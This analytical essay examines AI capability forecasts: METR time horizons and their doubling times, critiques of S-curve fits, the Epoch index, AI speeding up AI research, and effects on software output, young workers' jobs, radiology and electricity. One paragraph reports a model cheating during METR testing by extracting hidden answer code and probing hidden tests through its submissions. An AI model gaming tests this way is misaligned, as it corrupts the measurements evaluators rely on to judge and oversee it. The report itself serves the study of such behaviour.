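A 12-hour horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace, and models usually finish much faster than people do, as METR (2026) explained in a January note. A model's chance of success also varies across 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

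| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
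| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

### One record, three doubling times

In the same January release, METR fitted an exponential to the record from three different starting years. The horizon doubled every 197 days in the fit to all leading models since 2019, every 131 days in the fit starting in 2023, and every 89 days in the fit starting in 2024. The last column of this table extends each rate for two years from Opus 4.5.

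| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these tasks would take less than two weeks, about six weeks and forty weeks. Someone planning for AI in 2027 would prepare for quite different things in each case, yet each rate is correct for its part of the record.

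The choice of tasks also affects the rate. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's earlier set of 170 tasks. The larger set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line steeper. METR considers the larger set better but says the two sets probably measure slightly different trends.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation of horizons, a penalty that made every model's curve too shallow. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50 per cent near the edge of the data, and a shallower curve gets there at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR (2026). This hardly changes the trend, because a 20 per cent reduction is only about a third of one doubling, and the horizon had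 doubled more than six times since GPT-4.

The next update is a rough test of the three rates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newer results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

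OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Extending the three rates from Opus 4.5 to that month gives about 14, 24 and 49 hours. The result was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is between the forecasts from the two faster rates. A forecast based on the whole record since 2019 would have been too low by almost a factor of three. This is only a rough test, because the November figure comes from a different set of tasks and the starting value could be wrong by a factor of two.

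The more recent data therefore gave the better forecast, as one would expect if the trend changed in 2024. The most likely cause is the arrival of models that reason step by step. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. But a forecaster can't always trust the latest stretch of a trend, as the airspeed record showed after 1965. Whether to trust it here depends on how long step-by-step reasoning can keep producing gains.

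### Where the measurement runs out

METR has warned on its results page since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks. That set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. In February, METR (2026) had already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks.

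The estimate for Opus 4.6, which is near that edge, shifted by hours when METR changed the data behind it. METR tried replacing all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This made its record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them the curve dropped more steeply on long tasks. Leaving out the tasks published online lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems.

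Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR found that its researchers' estimates were usually within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks that look longest are likely to be those whose length was overestimated, so the highest horizons are probably too high. One correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven and a half hours, though METR considers the exact size of the correction very uncertain.

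Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting cheating runs as successes gives a higher horizon than counting them as failures, and excluding them gives a third value. None of these choices is obviously right, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly.

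These problems limit what anyone can conclude from the latest data points. A factor-of-two error is one doubling, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. An error that size is small enough to judge whether the trend of the past three years exists, but too large to judge whether it sped up last spring. As Lee pointed out after the release of Opus 4.6, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

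### The S-curve with its turning point in 2025

METR rejects an S-curve because the growth has shown no sign of slowing. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and estimated that growth had been slowing since the curve's inflection point on 6 June 2025.

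In METR's figures at the time, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the fitted curve must have been near 100 minutes in June. Given the curve's shape, that is half its ceiling, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

They chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, which largely explains this result. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, by 10 per cent, the error is about 17 minutes, or 299 when squared. If it gives GPT-4 twice its estimated 5.4 minutes, the error is 5.4 minutes, or 29 when squared. A 10 per cent miss on the newest model therefore adds about ten times as much to the total squared error as a miss by a factor of two on GPT-4.

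METR measured errors in logarithms, so an error of a factor of two counts about fifty times as much as one of 10 per cent. In minutes, a 10 per cent error on a recent model can outweigh a factor-of-two error on an early one, so minimising errors in minutes means fitting the last few models closely and almost ignoring the rest. Over a few months, an exponential measured in minutes looks nearly straight, as does the middle of a logistic curve. The logistic fit therefore placed the inflection among the latest points, as such fits tend to do.

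On this measure, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The three acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because METR had not tried to minimise this error. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

Newer models soon passed the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR put it at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. The uncertainty range included 200 minutes, so that result alone didn't rule out the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. Recent models score higher on METR's newer tasks, which might raise the equivalent ceiling to about five hours, but five hours is only the bottom of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, ruled out the simple S-curve.

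Ge, Bastani and Bastani also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability that a language model gets from training on text and one for the reasoning ability added later. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. Total growth continued because reasoning ability became its main source just as growth in basic ability slowed.

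When S-curves with well-separated inflection points multiply, the growth rate of their product provably falls in steps. Suppose three curves have the same growth rate. Before the first inflection, all three grow exponentially and their growth rates add, so the product grows at three times the rate of each. After the first curve flattens, the product grows at twice the rate of a single curve, and after the second flattens, at the same rate as a single curve. It levels off after the last inflection. In the earlier example of stacked S-curves, people switch to the best technology, whereas here the technologies multiply each other's effects.

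The proof is correct, but in its simple version growth slows in steps after each inflection, whereas in METR's record the horizon's doubling time got shorter after 2023. The fitted model avoids this mismatch by including reasoning only from the first reasoning models onward. Its forecast stayed close to METR's original seven-month doubling until July 2026 and then began to level off. Extending a seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about six hours for that July, less than half of what Mythos Preview had reached in March. Both forecasts were too low, and the November results show no sign of levelling off after July.

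The claim that growth had already begun to slow has therefore failed, but the broader point that the record can't rule out a future plateau still stands. Extending the trend assumes that another source of progress will take over when reasoning stops improving. METR is right that fitted ceilings are unreliable, but that isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

### What a tenfold gain means

An exponential forecast assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using one flexible curve for all the systems.

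The curve was close to straight for most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, the half-hour tasks in METR's set were barely harder than the two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This model also predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than the straight-line version did, on all twelve measures. Its predictions improved most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

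They don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the result, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may track ability well even where the figures in minutes are off, but a particular number of minutes is a less reliable description of what a model can do.

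For forecasting, the most important unknown is how much harder tasks become for an AI as they get longer than 30 hours. METR's January tasks provide no evidence about this, and nobody has measured it, yet forecasts about tasks that take months depend on it. If week-long tasks are barely harder for an AI than day-long ones, the time horizon could rise sharply with little real improvement. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better.

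Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. If so, whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the scale used. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its logarithm has grown roughly linearly, and the data don't determine which is the better measure of capability. This is a strong objection to saying that AI became "ten times more capable", but a weaker objection to a forecast about the horizon itself, which anyone can check.

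### A steady index and a sudden jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability in points rather than minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. The best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The best score has kept close to that pace since.

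The index agrees well with METR's series. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, and the slower rate before April 2024 would mean one every seven or eight. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the rule was derived from models that METR had tested.

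Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the same period, look very different. The test puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments, where it must work out the rules for itself. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when it came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Both records can be accurate. Suppose ability rises steadily by 15 points a year, and three tests each contain problems of nearly equal difficulty. A model has an even chance of solving a problem on test A when its ability is 150, on test B at 160 and on test C at 170. Each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.2.

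| Ability | Month | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 155 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| 160 | 8 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 165 | 12 | 100% | 98% | 2% | 67% |
| 170 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The average rises in a straight line, while test B goes from 2 to 98 per cent in eight months. Someone who followed only test B would see little progress for months and then an apparent breakthrough. Benchmark designers make such jumps more likely because they pick problems that current models can't solve, so scores on every new test start near zero.

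ARC-AGI-3 would probably not qualify as a robust discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, because the test is only a few months old and has no established trend to depart from. Its scores also depend on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that drew on OpenAI's own tools and 62.7 per cent on the neutral version, a 37-point difference unrelated to progress over time.

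A smooth average can hide sudden changes. An index built from dozens of tests would barely move if one important skill appeared overnight. A forecaster can extend the Epoch index with some confidence and still not know which test AI will master next, or whether that test measures the skill that matters to a hospital or an army.

### What could slow the trend

Money is the most obvious limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for a year, it would reach almost $800,000 a day. That obviously won't happen, though the price of a given ability may fall enough to keep use growing for some time.

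Spending on training matters more for the trend. Suppose the horizon depends only on spending, and doubles every four months while spending triples every year. If spending then grew by only 50% a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about eleven months. The real effect would be smaller, because progress also comes from better methods. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, the trend depends heavily on investors' willingness to keep paying.

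Electricity could slow the trend even if funding continues. Companies can order more chips within months, but power stations and grid connections usually take years. Developers can work around a local shortage by spreading their computing over several sites, but they still can't double their electricity supply every four months. For the horizon to keep doubling at that rate, a growing share of the improvement must come from using each chip more efficiently.

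The supply of training data is a more complicated limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have already found a partial substitute in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method can generate its own training data as long as a computer can check the answers.

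Extending a trend works much less well for tasks where success is vaguely defined or slow to appear. METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend based on checkable tasks may therefore continue while progress on other work is slower, and extending METR's chart would not show the difference.

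Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up the growth of the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by shifting resources, but once the share reaches half, the amount can't grow much faster than the company's total computing. The argument is sound and based on a specific driver that could weaken, but the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

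There are also signs that the older driver is still producing gains. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time. Continued improvement in text prediction would count against the idea that basic ability levelled off in 2024, though it may not lead to longer horizons.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

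The main argument for faster growth is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If better models make research faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again, a process called recursive self-improvement. Von Foerster assumed the same kind of feedback in human populations, where more people would be better at keeping one another alive.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing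 power as the main cause.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Part of the case also depends on three unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls the acceleration convincing but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

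Naam adds that Anthropic was behind its rivals and catching up, which would make its trend line steeper than the whole field's. The Epoch index fits this reading, since the best public score rose about as fast after October 2025 as before, but it excludes whatever companies have not made public. METR also disagrees with Imas and Garicano about how much extra spending contributed. Unlike them, METR saw the internal data, so its judgement deserves more weight on Anthropic, though less than it would if the evidence were public.

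According to figures published by OpenAI, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

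These success rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. At OpenAI, agents failed on just over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the same autumn that METR's tests gave the best models a horizon of a working week. Naam calculates that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that projections from benchmarks were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for tasks that nobody could have completed as given.

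Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmarks imply, but OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest otherwise. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two pairs of percentages shows the task length at a given success rate doubling every three to five months, about as fast as on METR's chart. Naam looked at the 80 per cent level from June to October, so both results could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Researchers may also have started giving their agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

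AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the evidence doesn't show whether the speed-up will reinforce itself. That depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Suppose the horizon now takes four months to double. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling times are 4, 3.6, 3.2 months and so on. These add up to 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite, like the population in von Foerster's forecast. If each doubling takes 10 per cent more time instead, growth keeps slowing.

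Chips are an example of the second case, since each doubling needed more researchers than the last. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. He calculates that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. The training pauses that companies announced in 2026 could also delay it.

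The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. After an initial doubling of four months, the next would take 3.6 months if progress were speeding up and 4.4 if it were slowing. METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, so METR would need several more doublings to detect the difference.

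## Do AI's effects follow from its capabilities?

Even with a perfect forecast of METR's time horizons, a hospital wouldn't know how many doctors to train, and a power company wouldn't know how many plants to build. Before a capability has an effect, the system has to be reliable and cheap enough to use. Firms have to adopt it and rearrange their work around it, customers have to want more of what those firms produce, and the law has to allow its use. AI's effects on output and jobs have so far been smaller or later than one would expect from its test scores. These steps can also magnify an effect, and forecasts of computing's electricity use have been both too high and too low.

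### Reliability, checking and adoption

People still have to check much of what AI produces. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, and an AI tries it first and succeeds with probability p. The person spends v hours checking the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task themselves. On average this takes v + (1 − p)·t hours, so the AI saves time only if v is less than p·t.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two and a half, and the person must redo any failed attempt. An AI with a 50 per cent success rate adds half an hour to the work on average, while one with a 90 per cent success rate saves 1.1 hours. A firm would sensibly ignore the first and buy the second, so use could rise suddenly even if the success rate had climbed smoothly. Quicker checking can matter just as much. If checking took half an hour, even the weaker AI would save an hour and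 a half.

Firms have adopted AI fairly gradually. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. Firms expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22 per cent within six months. It stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and reached 22 per cent in the summer (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). Firms' plans were therefore a good forecast, if slightly early. They had also been accurate in the first half of 2025, when about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months (Federal Reserve, 2026).

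Those figures don't form a single trend line because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The change accounts for part of the apparent doubling since mid-2025. The survey also counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has automated its customer service.

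### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

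The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things changed at the company in those months too, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. This could be too low, because the comparison removes gains that reached everyone at once, or too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them indistinguishable from zero.

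Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, then grew gradually with use, reaching twice the earlier level after about nine months. Price was no obstacle, since spending on the main tool, Claude Code, was still a small fraction of an engineer's salary after rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped mainly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a human looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

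The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also didn't undo a larger share of their changes. But neither check shows how valuable the added code was, and some defects take years to surface. Conditions at the company were also close to ideal, with no limit on tool spending and many new projects. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in newer code, but only 12 per cent, and not statistically significant, in code begun before 2022. A bank with forty-year-old software would probably see a gain closer to 12 per cent.

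### More code, but few more releases

Software is useful only once someone releases it and others use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. The table shows developers' output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

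| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, so a forecast of software output based on commits would have been far too high. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to "weak links", the stages that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

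A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If X doubles while H stays at 1, output rises by 21 per cent. If X rises tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. But if AI doubles both X and H, so that people can also review and release twice as much, output doubles. The same improvement in AI can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on which stages it reaches.

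Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more than it used to. Sales and use of the finished product would be a better measure, and the result is even weaker by that measure. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

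### The gap in young workers' employment

Even if AI makes workers more productive, the effect on jobs depends on demand. When programmers produce twice as much, a company can employ half as many or build twice as much software. The clearest sign of job losses so far is among people at the start of their careers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast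 as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

There was no similar gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent. The gap among the young came mainly from companies hiring fewer young workers, and it appeared where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

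Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline in juniors' share of hires than AI does, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with, and rankings of jobs by exposure to remote work and to AI have a correlation of 0.77. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of hires. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

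The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

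In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for remote work, and that remote work doesn't naturally explain why the gap is largest where AI replaces tasks. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

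The two studies partly measure different things, since one counts young people in work and the other counts juniors among new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, before the latest widening. That widening is the best evidence that AI has some effect, because the shift to remote work happened years earlier. But an effect of uncertain size in one age group is a poor basis for forecasting employment as a whole. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once warned AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. More recently he has said it may also transform and expand some kinds of work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

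### Hinton and the radiologists

The article's title refers to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better than they do within five years, or ten at most.

In tests in 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent since Hinton spoke in 2016. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The economist Gans quotes a lower figure of $520,000, but that is still 48 per cent more than in 2015. Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places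 in 2025.

Reliability is part of the reason AI isn't replacing radiologists. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. Radiologists also spend only 36 per cent of their time reading images, and the rest on talking with patients and other doctors, teaching and administration. In addition, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

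Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster to produce. If AI had taken over all image reading by then, and the other 64 per cent of their work had grown in line with caseloads, hospitals would have needed 80 per cent as many radiologists as in 2018 (1.25 × 0.64). The profession would have shrunk painfully but survived.

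Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis. That narrower forecast was much closer, but his advice was about careers, and following it would have been a mistake. Radiology training takes five or six years, so hospitals that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be missing several years of new ones.

Radiology is a weaker guide to other occupations than people often suggest. Training places limit the number of radiologists, so a modest fall in demand might affect their pay before their numbers. Few programmers or call-centre workers are covered by a law that requires someone in their occupation to sign off the result. Sign-off rules can also change. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow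 by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. That forecast implicitly assumes that a human will still have to make the final reading.

### Electricity for computers

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet already used 13 per cent of American electricity, and that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. They assumed, among other things, that a typical computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, several times what most of them drew. Researchers at Berkeley Lab put the actual share at about 3 per cent, even including telephone networks and the factories that made the equipment, and a decade later it was still far below half.

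In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* that computing in the world's data centres had risen 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had risen by only 6 per cent, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). Processors had become more efficient, each server ran more programs at once, and companies had moved their computing from small server rooms to giant data centres that waste less power on cooling.

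These figures imply that computing grew by about 26 per cent a year while the electricity needed for each unit of it fell by 20 per cent a year. Total electricity use therefore grew by only about 1 per cent a year, since 1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.01. But the result is very sensitive to either rate. If the electricity needed per unit had fallen by only 10 per cent a year, total use would have grown by 13 per cent a year.

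Growth then sped up, because a company can move to an efficient data centre only once and AI brought a new kind of demand. The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17 per cent. Extending the slow growth of 2010–18 would have given a forecast of about 215 TWh for 2025, less than half the IEA's estimate. The IEA and Masanet's team did not use identical methods, but that can't explain such a large difference.

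Forecasters who extended the growth of computing in 1999 therefore predicted far too much electricity use, and those who extended the flat electricity use of the 2010s would have predicted far too little. They would have done better to forecast computing and efficiency separately and ask what drove each. Even that leaves a lot of uncertainty. In 2025 the IEA projected about 945 TWh for 2030, which requires growth of about 14 per cent a year from 2025. Growth of 8 per cent a year would give about 710 TWh.

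World totals also hide local shortages. Data centres use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity but more than a fifth of Ireland's. In December 2025, the Irish energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to cover their demand. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to be ready to cut their consumption in an emergency. Such rules will make developers choose other places or build their own power stations, so a forecast for Dublin could be wrong even if the world forecast is right.

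### Forecasts of explosive growth

Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. In a 2021 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 per cent a year. The economy would then double in under three years, rather than the 23 it takes at today's rate of about 3 per cent.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a larger population has more ideas, which raise output and let the population grow further. This feedback would explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. It ended with the demographic transition, when extra output no longer led to more people. AI could restart it if extra output bought computers that do research.

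A simple version of the model shows what follows if machines can do every kind of work:

1. Output is A·K, where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers, and A is the level of technology.
2. The economy reinvests a fixed share s of output in more machines, so dK/dt = s·A·K.
3. A fixed share of output also pays for AI researchers. Technology then grows at the rate c·A·K / A^β, where c is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
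4. Combining the last two steps, A^β eventually rises in proportion to K. Putting this back into step 2 gives dK/dt = a·K^(1 + 1/β), where a is another constant.

This is the equation von Foerster used for population, with machines in place of people. If ideas get harder to find, the explosion comes later but still happens. Bloom and his colleagues, who measured the growing research effort behind Moore's law, estimated β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With that value, each doubling of the machines takes 21 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, K would reach infinity after about 48 years.

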